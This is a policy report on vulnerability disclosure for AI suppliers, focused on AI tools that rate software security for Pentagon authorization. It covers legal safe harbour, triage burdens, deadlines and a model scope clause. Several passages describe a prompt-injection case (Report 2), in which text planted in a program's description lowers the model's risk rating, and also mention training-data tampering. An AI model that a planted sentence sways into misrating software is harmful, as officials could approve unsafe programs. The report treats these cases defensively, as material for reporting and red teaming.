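None of these programmes' annual reports gives the share of finders who never get an answer, which would be the most direct test of the "mailbox" worry. Some finders have gone unanswered, such as the researcher who emailed CISA nine times about its exposed keys. At Commerce, the problem seems instead to be that reports reach somebody and then stall. The auditors attributed the delays mainly to poor coordination among researchers, the contractor and the Department's bureaus. At first, the contractor notified bureaus by hand, and the bureaus had limited access to reports about their own systems.

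### The work for a small supplier

The contractor pilot is the best guide to how much work a small company might face. Its 41 companies, mostly small or medium-sized, received 1,019 reports, or about 25 each over the year. The Center's staff screened out the 60% that were not actionable, which left an average of about ten per company. Companies that joined partway through would have received somewhat more over a full year, and the average does not show how many reports the most affected companies received.

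In the Center's survey of participants, 73% said they had benefited greatly and 20% a little, and all of them wanted the pilot to continue. But they had volunteered, and companies that expected the work to be a burden would probably have stayed out. One participant said the hardest part was the start, when researchers' tools "put a very strong load on our systems". Much of the work may come early, since the permanent programme received 723 reports in its first seven months but only 231 in the whole of 2025.

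Low-quality reports were common long before AI could write them. Two-thirds of the submissions in CISA's first report were not valid. Paying for reports seems to raise the invalid share. The Department of Defense says it received 1,189 reports in Hack the Pentagon, its 2016 bounty trial with HackerOne, of which 138 were valid and new. The trial cost $150,000, about half of it in rewards. The rest comes to roughly $63 per report received, although that may not include the time of the staff who fixed the bugs.

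Reports of model errors are likely to take longer to handle, as the experience of the DEF CON judges suggests. A start-up that received 25 such reports a year and spent two working days on each would use 50 days, about a fifth of one engineer's working year. A company with a Pentagon contract could probably spare the time, but it would be a serious burden for a firm of five people that had sold one trial licence.

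H.R. 872 limits compliance costs by exempting contracts of up to $350,000. The exemption is simple, but a contract's price is a poor measure of a rating tool's influence. A cheap tool could affect software approvals across the whole Department.

Shared triage would help more. The National Labor Relations Board, a small agency, told CISA that it lacked "large teams and infinite resources" and that the platform's initial checks improved its security. A contractor in the Pentagon's pilot said comparable expertise would otherwise have been too expensive. A shared service could help even more with rating tools, because its staff would learn how to rerun a disputed rating and could use that knowledge at each company.

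But these services have limits. The Pentagon's contractor programme covers publicly accessible web assets, so it could handle the portal bug in Report 1 but not an error in a tool on a restricted network. Enrolment is also slow. Vice said that preparing one company took two federal employees working eight-hour days. If that means one day per company, reaching the programme's goal of 1,500 companies would take 3,000 person-days, or about 13 years of one person's time. The defence industry has an estimated 300,000 companies. The Center hopes that AI tools will speed up enrolment.

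Funding can also lapse. The Center stopped taking reports for contractors when the pilot ended in 2022 and did not start again until June 2024, although every company that answered the survey wanted it to continue. CISA's *VDP Platform Fact Sheet* (2024) promised funding for the civilian platform only through February 2025, and it is unclear who has paid for it since. A supplier that relied entirely on a shared service would need another way to receive reports if it closed.

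### AI-written reports

The strongest recent evidence for the objection that handling outside reports is too burdensome comes from private bug bounty programmes that received large numbers of AI-written reports. In curl's programme, for example, the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities fell below 5%.

The Pentagon's own programme had no such surge up to February 2026. Its running total of reports rose from 57,411 in September 2025, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *VDP BugBytes* (2025), to 58,981 five months later. That is about 314 reports a month, fewer than the roughly 380 a month it received in 2024. The actionable share fell from 54% over the programme's life to about 47% in those five months, a much smaller change than curl's.

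The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon's standing programme pays nothing, so someone who has an AI tool write 100 doubtful reports gains little by sending them there. This is encouraging for HackerOne's proposal, which asks for a disclosure policy but not a bounty. However, the figures stop in February 2026, and AI tools have become much better at finding vulnerabilities since then. Better tools could also lead to more correct reports, which a small supplier might struggle to handle too.

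One way to limit the volume of reports is to ban automated tools. The contractor that ran the Department of Commerce's portal did this without the Department's knowledge. Only three of the 24 large agencies that the Department's Office of Inspector General examined had such a ban, and Commerce dropped its own when the auditors pointed it out. The auditors used automated tools on systems that the Department's disclosure policy omitted, and confirmed exploitable vulnerabilities at six websites or internet addresses. A ban would have kept honest researchers from finding these vulnerabilities but would not have stopped criminals.

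Asking for evidence is a better filter. The Pentagon's contractor programme uses working demonstrations of an attack to reduce false reports. The researcher in Report 2 could meet that standard by supplying the planted sentence and the two ratings. But a rule requiring a working attack would exclude Report 3, which involves no attack. The engineer in that case could provide equivalent evidence in a few minutes by sending the program, the tool's rating and the scan that contradicts the rating.

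AI could also do the first round of triage, though it would make errors too. Suppose a supplier receives 1,000 reports and 50 are real, about the same share as at curl. If an AI filter correctly rejects 90% of the bad reports but wrongly rejects 10% of the real ones, staff would read 140 reports instead of 1,000, and nearly a third of them would be real. However, the filter would also reject five real reports before any person saw them. Whether this is acceptable depends on which five they are, so the supplier would need somebody to check a sample of the rejections.

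If the supplier of a rating tool used the same model to rate software and to screen complaints about its ratings, a model that had learned to treat stored passwords as minor might dismiss Report 3 for the same reason. Using a different company's model to screen complaints would help somewhat, but Jafarikhah and colleagues found that models from five developers shared many of their errors. A person should probably review complaints that the tool has *underrated* something.

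### The cost of a contractor mandate

There is no good public figure for the cost of a general mandate. HR 872 authorises no funding, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 872 Introduced* (2025). Agencies would have to write and enforce the rules within their existing budgets, and contractors would pay for their own programmes or try to recover the cost through higher prices.

*H.R. 5255, Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act of 2024* (2024) is the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the bill's predecessor. Its public summary gives no dollar figure, and the Office does not appear to have published an estimate for H.R. 872. Such estimates mainly cover the federal budget, so they would be of little use for judging how much staff time a small supplier would need.

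It is also unclear whether any trade association or agency has formally opposed H.R. 872 because of the burden. The House's voice vote and Microsoft's support suggest that opposition was not strong, but a voice vote does not record who objected, and small contractors are less likely than Microsoft to have anyone following the bill.

HackerOne's narrower proposal would cost far less in total because only a limited number of companies sell tools that rate software for the Pentagon. The Department could pay for one triage service for all of them, and its staff could rerun disputed ratings on the restricted network where outside triage companies cannot work. Each supplier would still have to correct its own model, and nobody has published figures on how much that costs or how often it succeeds.

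## What a disclosure policy for an AI supplier should contain

A supplier can take much of its policy from three documents. *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (ISO/IEC 29147, 2018) is the international standard for companies that receive vulnerability reports. *Recommendations for Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* (Schaffer, Mell and colleagues, 2023), also numbered SP 800-216, gives NIST's advice to federal agencies. CISA published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* on 15 July 2026 with the National Security Agency and partner organisations in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK.

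The July guidance is for software manufacturers and online service providers, including companies that sell rating tools. But it does not mention AI, and it defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit. It is also voluntary, as TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* points out.

The ISO standard requires the published policy to include only a preferred way to make contact. It recommends clauses on scope, report contents, secure communication, what finders can expect to hear, publication and recognition. Legal protection and a disclosure timeline are optional. If the Department required only "a policy that meets ISO/IEC 29147", it could get little more than an email address.

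### Systems and versions in scope

The scope clause defines which systems finders may test and report on, usually by listing products, websites and supported versions. CISA and its partners advise suppliers to make the scope as wide as possible, because attackers ignore such boundaries.

The policy should cover every part of a rating tool that can change a rating, including the model, the supplier's instructions to it, the documents it searches and the software that passes it scan files. The supplier should give each combination of these parts its own version number so that a finder can identify it.

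Old versions of an AI model matter more than old versions of ordinary software. If version 3 rated a program "low" in March and version 4 replaced it in June, the program's approval still depends on version 3's rating. The supplier should accept reports about a retired version for as long as officials rely on its ratings.

The policy should also accept reports about errors that may come from a model the supplier rents. Schaffer and colleagues recommend that when a government system contains faulty commercial software, the government forward the report to the developer, follow its progress and keep the finder informed. A supplier can do the same with a model developer, so that the engineer in Report 3 does not have to start the reporting process again at another company.

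### Kinds of report

Policies usually invite reports of "security vulnerabilities", and Schaffer and colleagues expressly limit their advice to these. The ISO/IEC standard's definition is somewhat wider and covers behaviour that violates "an implicit or explicit security policy". That might include Report 3 if the supplier had a rule against rating any program with a stored password "low".

Naming accuracy failures in the policy is safer than relying on that argument. The clause should cover ratings that are too high or too low, and explanations that contradict the evidence. It also has to exclude complaints from people who simply prefer another rating, which is the hardest part to word.

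### Permitted testing

A clause limiting how finders may test protects the system and its users from harm during those tests. CISA and its partners advise suppliers to permit a wide range of methods but to limit exploitation to the minimum needed to confirm a vulnerability. They list copying data and "repeatedly accessing the system" among the activities a policy may prohibit.

A supplier that copied the agencies' list would make accuracy failures almost impossible to demonstrate, because a finder needs many runs to establish an error rate and has to keep the ratings and scans as evidence. The agencies probably had in mind someone who repeatedly exploits a security hole. The policy should instead set an allowance, perhaps a few hundred runs a day, and let finders keep the results of their own tests. A limit is reasonable because every run costs the supplier money.

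Researchers should run tests that try to change a rating on a separate copy of the tool, loaded with made-up programs. If the researcher in Report 2 planted the sentence in a real submission, an official might approve an unsafe program before anyone read the report.

### What computer-misuse law covers

Researchers who fear a lawsuit or prosecution may not report what they find. In *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, its 2020 order to civilian agencies, CISA gave this as a reason for requiring legal assurances. That supports HackerOne's case for a protected channel, although the passage includes no figures on how many people stay silent.

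The main US law on computer misuse is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, or going beyond the access one has. It carries both criminal and civil penalties, as Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations* explains. Federal prosecutors decide whether to bring charges under the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a section of their manual that limits prosecutions in several ways:

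- **Access without authorization.** Prosecutors will not bring this charge if anyone with the power to permit the access had done so.
- **Exceeding authorized access.** Code or configuration must divide the computer into separate areas, such as user accounts, and the person must have knowingly entered a forbidden one. Breaking a contract or terms of service is generally not enough.
- **Good-faith security research.** Prosecutors should decline a case if the person accessed the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", and took care to avoid harm.

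The finder in Report 1 faces the most legal risk, because the Department lists opening somebody else's files on a shared web service as an example of a case it may bring. The research exception should protect that finder if the purpose was to test security. It is less clear how the Act applies to Report 2, where the researcher was allowed to fill in the description but used it to manipulate the model.

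Testing for accuracy, bias or toxic output may fall outside the research exception, because the tester is not looking for a security flaw. Someone who tests a tool through their own account should still be fairly safe from prosecution, since they have not entered a forbidden area and breaking the terms of service is not enough to prosecute them. But the Department treats an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter from the supplier as withdrawing authorization from then on. A researcher who kept testing for security flaws after such a letter could still invoke the research exception, but one who kept testing for accuracy might have no protection.

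The charging policy is also just guidance for prosecutors. It gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, and it does not stop a company from suing.

HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked the Justice Department to protect good-faith AI testing for harms beyond security. Its *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a letter to the White House science office, reported that this had not happened. The published policy section is still dated May 2022. HackerOne would benefit from the change, but the wording of the research exception supports its reading.

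Researchers also sought an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reports that the Librarian of Congress declined because there was too little evidence that the law deterred AI researchers, and because many of their methods do not bypass such protections. The second reason is mildly reassuring for people who test accuracy, since they mostly give a tool ordinary inputs and record its answers.

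State laws offer researchers little protection. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills, four of which had become law, and found that none makes researchers liable. But the bills also lack a safe harbour for authorized security research that uses a frontier model.

### What safe harbour can promise

A supplier can close much of this gap itself by authorizing tests of its own systems, so that a finder who follows the rules has authorization.

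CISA and its partners offer sample wording in which the supplier states that it considers research under the policy authorized, will not recommend or pursue legal action, and will make the authorization known if someone else sues. But the sample refers to "your security research", so a supplier that copied it could leave accuracy testing unprotected. "Your research into the security or accuracy of our systems" would cover all three reports.

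HackerOne launched its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. The statement covers good-faith testing of AI for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which would include the password error in Report 3. A company that adopts it promises not to sue researchers or report them for such testing, even if they bypass technical protections, and exempts them, "on a limited basis", from terms of service that would interfere. If somebody else brings a case, the company will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the company has the information.

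The statement covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so the supplier of a rating tool cannot authorize attacks on a model it rents or tests of a copy that the Pentagon runs on its own servers. It cannot bind prosecutors or other companies. It also covers only research reported to the supplier while the programme is active, so an engineer who told only the Department might not be covered.

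Adopting the statement also does not oblige a company to accept the resulting reports. HackerOne's explanation for customers, *Safe Harbor*, says that adoption does not change a programme's scope. A supplier could promise not to sue someone for testing its ratings, then close their report as out of scope.

The explanation adds two principles that the statement lacks. A company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it should not withdraw protection retroactively. A supplier's policy should include both, along with a promise not to send cease-and-desist letters to people who follow the rules.

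### Terms of service

A supplier that promises not to sue a researcher can still close the researcher's account. AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Terms that forbid automated queries or attempts to produce wrong output would prohibit much of the testing that a disclosure policy invites.

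The policy has to state whether it overrides the supplier's terms of service when the two conflict. IBM's *Safe Harbor Policy* waives any terms that conflict with its standard for good-faith security research, which is clearer than HackerOne's waiver on a "limited basis". An AI supplier could use similar wording for accuracy research and add that it will not suspend accounts for permitted testing. If an automated filter suspends an account by mistake, the supplier should restore it promptly.

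The model's developer may have its own terms. If its filters wrongly flag a researcher's tests as abuse, the developer might suspend the supplier's account, which would shut down the tool for everyone. The supplier should get the developer's permission before inviting anyone to test.

### Evidence and contact

An evidence clause specifies what a report must include so that staff can check it without guesswork. CISA and its partners suggest requiring a summary or a proof of concept (a working demonstration of the problem). Anthropic's bounty rules are stricter, requiring a working proof of concept and allowing the company to close theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI.

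Under the clause, a report of an accuracy failure should include the tool's version, the input, the rating, and the reason the rating is wrong. One example should be enough to open a case, and the supplier should do the repeated runs. CISA and its partners say an ideal report includes a "minimized" proof of concept, cut down to the part that triggers the bug. This could be bad advice for a model error, because shortening a scan file may change the rating. The finder should send the original file where possible.

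The contact clause gives finders a place to send reports. This is usually an email address or web form, which the supplier lists in a file called security.txt on its website. CISA and its partners suggest considering anonymous reports, and advise keeping vulnerability reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook or accidentally reveal them. A "report this rating" button inside the tool fits that advice if it sends reports to the triage team rather than the help desk.

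### Deadlines for security bugs

People who find flaws often set their own publication deadlines, whatever the supplier's policy says. Anthropic and Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for serious bugs in widely used products, both announced shorter deadlines in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic's apply to vulnerabilities it finds in other organisations' software.

| Finder | Present deadline | New deadline |
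|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, high and critical severity | 90 days | 30 days, from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic, all other severities | 90 days | 45 days, from 1 January 2027 |
| Google Project Zero, any severity | 90 days | 60 days, from 2 February 2027; 30 days, from 3 January 2028 |

Anthropic and Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* both give suppliers only seven days to fix a vulnerability that attackers are already using. Anthropic also gives suppliers less time for more dangerous bugs, but Project Zero does not, arguing that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a bug.

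Anthropic made the change because the old deadlines assumed that fixes took human effort and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug soon. AI has weakened both assumptions for ordinary software, but perhaps only the second for accuracy failures. AI can write a patch quickly, but retraining a model may still take months, and a supplier that rents its model has to wait for the developer. Meanwhile, a software company that left a password in its code and still won approval has already discovered that the model can miss this kind of flaw.

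A 30-day deadline is therefore reasonable for fixing the portal bug in Report 1, but it may be impossible to meet when the fix requires retraining a model. Thirty days is also far too long to wait before warning officials. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* makes the timeline for its own cases depend partly on whether mitigations (measures that reduce the danger before a full fix) are available. One mitigation for Report 3, a separate check for stored passwords, is available immediately.

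### Separate times for warning and repair

A supplier should therefore promise separate deadlines for issuing the warning and making the repair. CISA and its partners suggest acknowledging reports within two to three business days and set no single deadline for fixes. The other deadlines below are this report's suggestions, and the 30-day one matches what outside finders are moving toward.

| Step | Report 1: another supplier's scans on screen | Report 2: planted sentence lowers a rating | Report 3: stored passwords rated low |
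|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | 3 business days | 3 business days | 3 business days |
| Assess | 7 days | 7 days | 14 days, to rerun the test on fresh programs |
| Warn those affected | As soon as the supplier closes the hole | Within 2 business days of confirmation | Within 2 business days of confirmation |
| Repair | 30 days at most | 30 days for a safeguard, then further testing | 30 days for a rule or workaround, plus a target date for retraining |

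If the supplier has not finished assessing Report 3 after 14 days, it should send officials a provisional warning. Officials would have to do some extra checks if the warning turned out to be wrong, but without it they could let more unsafe programs through. The supplier should also explain any missed retraining date, since a target it can move without explanation commits it to very little.

### Publication and credit

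Publication lets customers protect themselves and puts pressure on suppliers to act. CISA and its partners advise against blanket non-disclosure agreements and against silent fixes, in which a supplier repairs a vulnerability without disclosing it. Silent fixes are especially harmful in a rating tool because officials would have no reason to recheck the programs that the old version misrated.

Officials need the details before the public does. Schaffer and colleagues recognise that an advisory may be meant only for a system's users. They recommend publishing temporary protective steps before a full fix is ready, and another advisory afterwards. For Report 3, the supplier would first send officials a private advisory to check for stored passwords separately, then a second identifying the version that had corrected the error. The supplier could publish a full account once officials had rechecked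 the affected programs.

To give the public some information earlier, Project Zero began a trial, announced by Willis (2025), in which it publishes the supplier's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a bug, without technical details. A rating tool's supplier could publish a similar notice that it was investigating an accuracy report. This would make the report harder for the supplier to suppress without telling dishonest companies what to exploit. Officials would still need the private warning, because they could do little with a notice that left out the details of the error.

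Finders usually get credit in the public advisory if they want it, though a government employee with a security clearance may prefer none. Without a public advisory, finders may get no credit, a problem that Schaffer and colleagues acknowledge. A supplier could send a private letter of thanks or name the finder later, when it publishes an advisory. It should also credit everyone whose reports helped reveal a pattern, because one report of a wrong rating may not have been enough to show it.

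### Disputes

Schaffer and colleagues recommend that staff who reject a vulnerability report explain why and reopen the case if the finder sends better evidence. This works when the question is whether a bug exists. When the report is about a wrong rating, the finder and the staff may agree on what the tool did but disagree about what it should have done.

When a supplier disputes a report, the policy should require it to say whether it denies that the error occurs, that the rating was wrong, or that the error matters. The finder should then be able to ask someone outside the supplier to review the decision. For a Pentagon tool, the reviewer could be a technical examiner at the Department with access to the restricted copy. If the error could make software look safer than it is, officials should learn of the dispute before it is resolved.

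### Records of outcomes

Records show whether a policy is working. Schaffer and colleagues recommend a database of reports for federal coordinators, and CISA and its partners advise suppliers to give senior managers figures and trends. They also recommend that suppliers look for others of the same kind after fixing a reported vulnerability, a step the Commerce Department often skipped.

The policy should require testing the repair of a model error on programs that the finder did not submit, and testing it again whenever the model or its instructions change. Transluce's policy lets it withhold some inputs that reveal a flaw, so that it can check whether a developer has really fixed the problem. A finder could do the same with a few misrated programs.

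The policy should also require the supplier to give the Department yearly totals of reports received, accepted and rejected, and of errors repaired, with security bugs and accuracy failures counted separately. A supplier that received 40 accuracy reports and accepted none would deserve a closer look, though the reports might all have been poor.

### Clauses for government use

Some finders may not be free to send in their evidence, although ordinary policies assume they are. The engineer in Report 3 has scans of real military software, which may be sensitive or classified, and a description of the blind spot could be classified too. A supplier cannot permit anyone to disclose such material, and its safe harbour cannot protect someone who does.

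The public reporting page should open with a warning not to submit classified or restricted information. It should direct government users to a second reporting channel on an approved network, where cleared staff can examine the original files. If classified material arrives at the public address by mistake, staff should isolate it, stop forwarding it and call a named government contact.

Sometimes the engineer can avoid the problem by writing a small, harmless program with a made-up password in it and running that through the tool. If the tool also rates this program "low", the engineer has an example the supplier can study without seeing any military code. The engineer would still need to check with a security officer before sending it.

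Cleared users may also worry that reporting an error will put their jobs at risk. The supplier should accept reports that the Department forwards without the finder's name, and promise not to complain to the finder's employer about a good-faith report, though it cannot guarantee how the employer will behave. Schaffer and colleagues recommend restricting finders' personal details to staff who need them. This is especially important when the supplier's customer is the finder's employer.

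The last government clause is a duty to notify affected agencies. Schaffer and colleagues recommend alerting a federal coordinator when a vulnerability affects a product that other agencies use. Their advice does not automatically apply to national security systems, so the Pentagon would have to adopt it. A rating tool's supplier may not know every official who has relied on a shared rating, but it can notify one central Pentagon office to pass on the warning.

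The notice should identify the affected versions and dates, the kind of program misrated, whether the ratings were too high or too low, and what officials can check in the meantime. It should also list the programs involved if the supplier has records of them. If the tool runs on government servers, the Department may be the only one with those records.

CISA and its partners recommend non-public disclosure for "government-off-the-shelf" software, which usually means software the government owns or had built for its own use. A commercial tool sold only to the Pentagon does not clearly fit that description, so the supplier's policy should state who decides when the public may learn of a flaw. Keeping the details secret should not delay notice to officials.

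### A model scope paragraph

An engineer who reports an error can point to something other than personal opinion, such as a scan result, a published rating rule or the supplier's stated error rate. An assessor who would have chosen "high" where the rules allow either "moderate" or "high" is only disagreeing. The following paragraph uses that distinction to accept all three example reports without asking the finder to diagnose the cause:

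> We accept reports from anyone about our rating service, including its web portal, models, instructions and file-handling software, in any version whose ratings a customer still relies on. You may report an exploitable weakness, an input that improperly changes a rating, or a rating or explanation that is wrong in ordinary use. A report of a wrong rating should include the tool's input and output, and the fact, recognised security standard, published rule or stated error rate that the output contradicts. One example is enough to open a case, and you do not need to know the cause. We will close a report that only expresses a preference for another rating if the evidence and our published rules reasonably support both ratings.

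## How the policy fits with contracts, testing and reporting duties

A policy only gets Report 3 to the supplier. The supplier's staff then have to find the cause, warn officials and correct the tool, and someone has to find the approvals that were based on wrong ratings. Several other duties overlap with this work, and some people would rely on those duties alone.

### Report 3 inside the company

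Whoever opens the report checks it for restricted material, attaches the tool's record of the disputed rating, and names one person to be responsible for the case until it closes. This is because reports stall between teams, which is largely what auditors found at the Commerce Department.

Security staff should look first, since some of the possible causes involve an attacker. They can narrow the causes down by changing one part of the system at a time and running the engineer's program again, several times for each change:

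| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Read the exact text that reached the model | The password is missing from it | A bug in the software that passes on scan files |
| Remove everything the program's supplier wrote | The rating rises | Planted or misleading text, as in Report 2 |
| Use the previous version of the tool | The rating is correct | A recent change to the tool |
| Use the rented model without the tool's instructions and documents | The rating is still too low | The developer's model |

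Tampering with the training data is the hardest cause to rule out. It can look exactly like an ordinary learned mistake, and the training records that might expose it belong to the model's developer.

If security staff find no attacker and no ordinary bug, the model team takes over and measures the error on new programs. The supplier should warn officials without waiting for the diagnosis. The case owner needs authority to send the warning without asking the sales department, which has a reason to delay it.

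The quickest correction is a rule that no program with a stored password can be rated "low". Applied crudely, this rule would cause harmless programs to be rated as dangerous, because programmers often leave dummy passwords in test files. The retest therefore needs some programs with working passwords and some with dummies.

The test also needs enough programs. If the tool still underrated 30% of programs with working passwords, it would have less than one chance in 1,000 of rating 20 of them correctly in a row, so 20 are enough to show that the original problem has shrunk. They are too few to support the supplier's promise of a 5% error rate, since a tool with exactly that rate would pass all 20 about 36% of the time. The supplier needs 59 correct ratings in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

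The supplier then tells the agency which version contains the correction. In an ordinary bug report this would be the end of the case.

### Finding the approvals that relied on the tool

Fixing the portal bug in Report 1 removes the vulnerability for all users, but correcting a rating tool does not change the ratings it has already given.

Suppose the faulty version rated 4,000 programs. A search of the stored scans finds 200 programs with passwords in their code, 60 of which the tool rated "low". Officials authorized 45 of the 60. Other offices accepted some of those authorizations under reciprocity, which added 30 approvals. An ordinary database search has therefore given the Department 75 decisions to consider.

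Few of the 75 may need reversing. The program's supplier may have since removed the password, or the official may have known about it from a penetration test and accepted the risk. Because each authorization is for a particular mission, the same program may be tolerable in one office and dangerous in another. The AI supplier can identify which ratings were wrong, but the authorizing official has to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

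The official could sensibly start with programs where the password still works and the decision relied mostly on the rating, then rank those by what an intruder could reach. The official might disconnect the worst of these the same day and, for others, add the password to the program's plan of action and milestones with a date for removing it. A program on an isolated training network could probably wait for its next scheduled review.

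It is hard to say how much work this would be. CSET searched public sources and the government's internal repositories for baseline data on how long authorizations take, and found none for the whole process or for its stages.

The search is much harder when the error has no marker like a stored password. If the tool was too generous, the Department could run all 4,000 stored inputs through the corrected version and have people review the programs whose ratings rise. The corrected version may also have errors, so it is worth checking a random sample by hand as well. But if reviewers checked 100 programs and found nothing wrong, up to 3% of the ratings, or 120 programs, could still be wrong. The Department would do better to check every program that controls something important and sample the rest.

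### The records this needs

None of this is possible unless the supplier and the Department have kept, for every rating:

- a run number, the date and the office that received the rating
- the versions of the model, its instructions, the documents it searches and the file-handling software
- the original input files, and the text that actually reached the model
- the rating and the reasons given for it
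- every authorization that relied on the rating, including those that other offices accepted.

Only the Department can supply the last item. Under its September 2026 instruction, the evidence package already includes model versions, and adding the tool's run number to each authorization would complete the link. Without that number, someone would have to email every office for the information.

The records must be kept for as long as any authorization depends on them, which may be longer than the contract or the supplier lasts. The contract should therefore require the supplier to hand over the records when the contract ends. A developer can change a hosted model without changing its name, so the contract should also ensure that the supplier gets either a fixed version or notice of each change. Because the archive lists the weaknesses of thousands of military programs, it should be stored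 on the Department's network rather than a start-up's.

### What the other safeguards catch

Suppliers and agencies have other ways to find errors, and each has a different blind spot.

| Safeguard | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI red teaming before release | Errors that testers think to look for, before anyone relies on the tool | Errors that depend on real programs or on the customer's setup |
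| Repeated red teaming after release | Errors that an update introduces | Whatever the testers keep overlooking |
| Continuous monitoring | Sudden changes in the tool's behaviour | Errors present from the first day |
| Feedback button in the tool | Ratings that look odd to a user | Plausible wrong ratings, and anything a person without an account sees |
| Incident reporting | Errors that have caused harm or nearly did | Errors that nobody has yet connected to any harm |
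| Public disclosure policy | Problems that nobody inside thought to look for | Errors visible only on restricted systems |

Red teaming is the strongest protection against the kind of error in Report 2, because testers can plant hundreds of misleading sentences in made-up programs and see which ones change a rating. It would catch the kind in Report 3 only if the testers thought to include stored passwords.

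Monitoring often looks for changes. If the share of programs rated "low" jumped from 40% to 55% after an update, staff would investigate. An error that was there from the start produces no jump. Monitoring could still catch the error in Report 3 if it compared each rating with the scan behind it and flagged any "low" rating where the scan had found something serious. That check takes little work, and a buyer should ask for it, but it finds only ratings that contradict the scan's own findings.

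Unlike a published disclosure policy, a contract can require every safeguard in the table and make the supplier pay for repairs, but having a contract doesn't by itself reveal errors.

### The case for leaving the public out

A reasonable opponent of HackerOne's proposal could say that the Pentagon needs no public channel for reporting errors in a tool the public never sees. Nearly everyone who sees the ratings works for the Department or for a company under contract to it. The Department can order its own people to report errors and put the supplier's duties in the contract. It can also test the tool as often as it likes, without inviting strangers to send AI-written complaints or publishing an address that attracts hostile attention.

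CSET's 2026 proposal for continuous, automated AI red teams strengthens this view, although CSET does not present it as an argument against disclosure policies. Once a system had met a set of critical security controls, officials would stop working through the rest as a checklist. Instead, AI agents would attack the system throughout its life. Programmes would pay for this with a fixed percentage of their budgets or a separate line in their cost estimates. Contractors could earn bonuses for responding quickly to what the agents found, and officials could automatically remove systems whose owners left known vulnerabilities unfixed. CSET rates the proposal as hard to carry out, and says that people with deep technical knowledge would still have to check the agents' output and keep them from turning against the systems they test.

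These agents would test the approved programs, not the rating tool, but they could still expose the tool's mistakes. If an agent broke into a program using the program's stored password, the break-in would show that the "low" rating was wrong, even if no official had doubted it, and would be better evidence than a second review of the paperwork.

The owners of the 45 approved programs would each remove a password, but possibly none of them would tell the company whose tool had missed it. To correct the tool, the red team would have to send its supplier every finding that contradicted a rating, and the supplier would have to accept these findings and look for a pattern. Each would essentially be an accuracy report, so the automated alternative still needs most of what HackerOne asked suppliers to provide. The agents might also miss what the rating tool missed if both ran on similar models.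 They would be little help with risk ratings that are too high, since failing to break into a program doesn't prove it safe.

CSET also wants a valid authorization for certain classes of system to give every service the immediate right to use the authorized system, with exceptions for missions such as nuclear command. That would save a lot of duplicated work, but each wrong rating would affect more services, so the record of who relied on which rating would matter more.

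The opponent is mostly right about Report 3. Its finder is an engineer in a military office, and a protected route inside the Department would serve that person better than a company's web form. The argument is weaker for the researcher in Report 2, who has no contract, and for the companies that submit code to Project Gatekeeper before they have one. A public address may be the only route for them.

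### The reporting programme in the fiscal 2027 defence bill

The AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme in the House's defence bill is the government-run alternative closest to becoming law. In the text that a House Armed Services subcommittee released in May 2026, a "covered AI incident" includes degraded performance, foreseeable harm, actual unintended harm, and operation outside approved safety, legal or mission limits.

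A "covered AI vulnerability" is an "exploitable weakness, vulnerability, or systemic issue" that could, among other things, materially affect mission performance or produce unintended behaviour. Report 3 may fit this definition better than that of an incident, since an error rate that emerges from months of ratings is not really an event. Whether it does depends on whether "exploitable" applies to "systemic issue" as well as to "weakness". On either reading, at least one of the two definitions should cover the report. A single odd rating with no consequences would probably meet neither definition.

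The programme would have more power than any supplier's channel for receiving reports. The Secretary would have to require prompt reporting to a designated official, who would decide whether each case needed a local, single-programme or Department-wide response. A Department-wide case would require a written correction plan and confirmation that any promised safeguards were in place before the system stayed in use. The official could also issue alerts, and the programme would need a way to obtain logs, system data and model information promptly. Congress would receive yearly figures from 2027 to 2031.

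The bill bars "adverse contract action", as well as action against staff, in response to good-faith reports. The supplier of a rating tool could therefore report an error in its own tool without losing the contract for reporting it, though it might still lose the contract because of the error.

Besides lacking a public channel, the text does not specify who must report, what counts as "prompt", or whether the Department must tell the supplier or recheck old authorizations. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, also found many of the details vague.

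The wording may have changed since May. The U.S. House's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as reported by the full committee in June, renumbered the programme from section 1501 to 1502. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office (2026), in *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures*, says the programme would cover risks from "human-machine teaming", a phrase missing from the May text. If the final version includes that phrase, an official's habit of accepting the tool's ratings too readily might count as a reportable problem. Jacobs and two colleagues, one of them a Republican, also introduced the programme as a separate bill in August.

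The June bill also has a section 1507 headed "Federal contractor vulnerability disclosure policy", the same heading as the main section of H.R. 872. The House would have had little reason to include the contractor mandate again if Congress had enacted it the year before. The heading is the best sign so far, though not proof, that Congress dropped section 1514 from the fiscal 2026 law.

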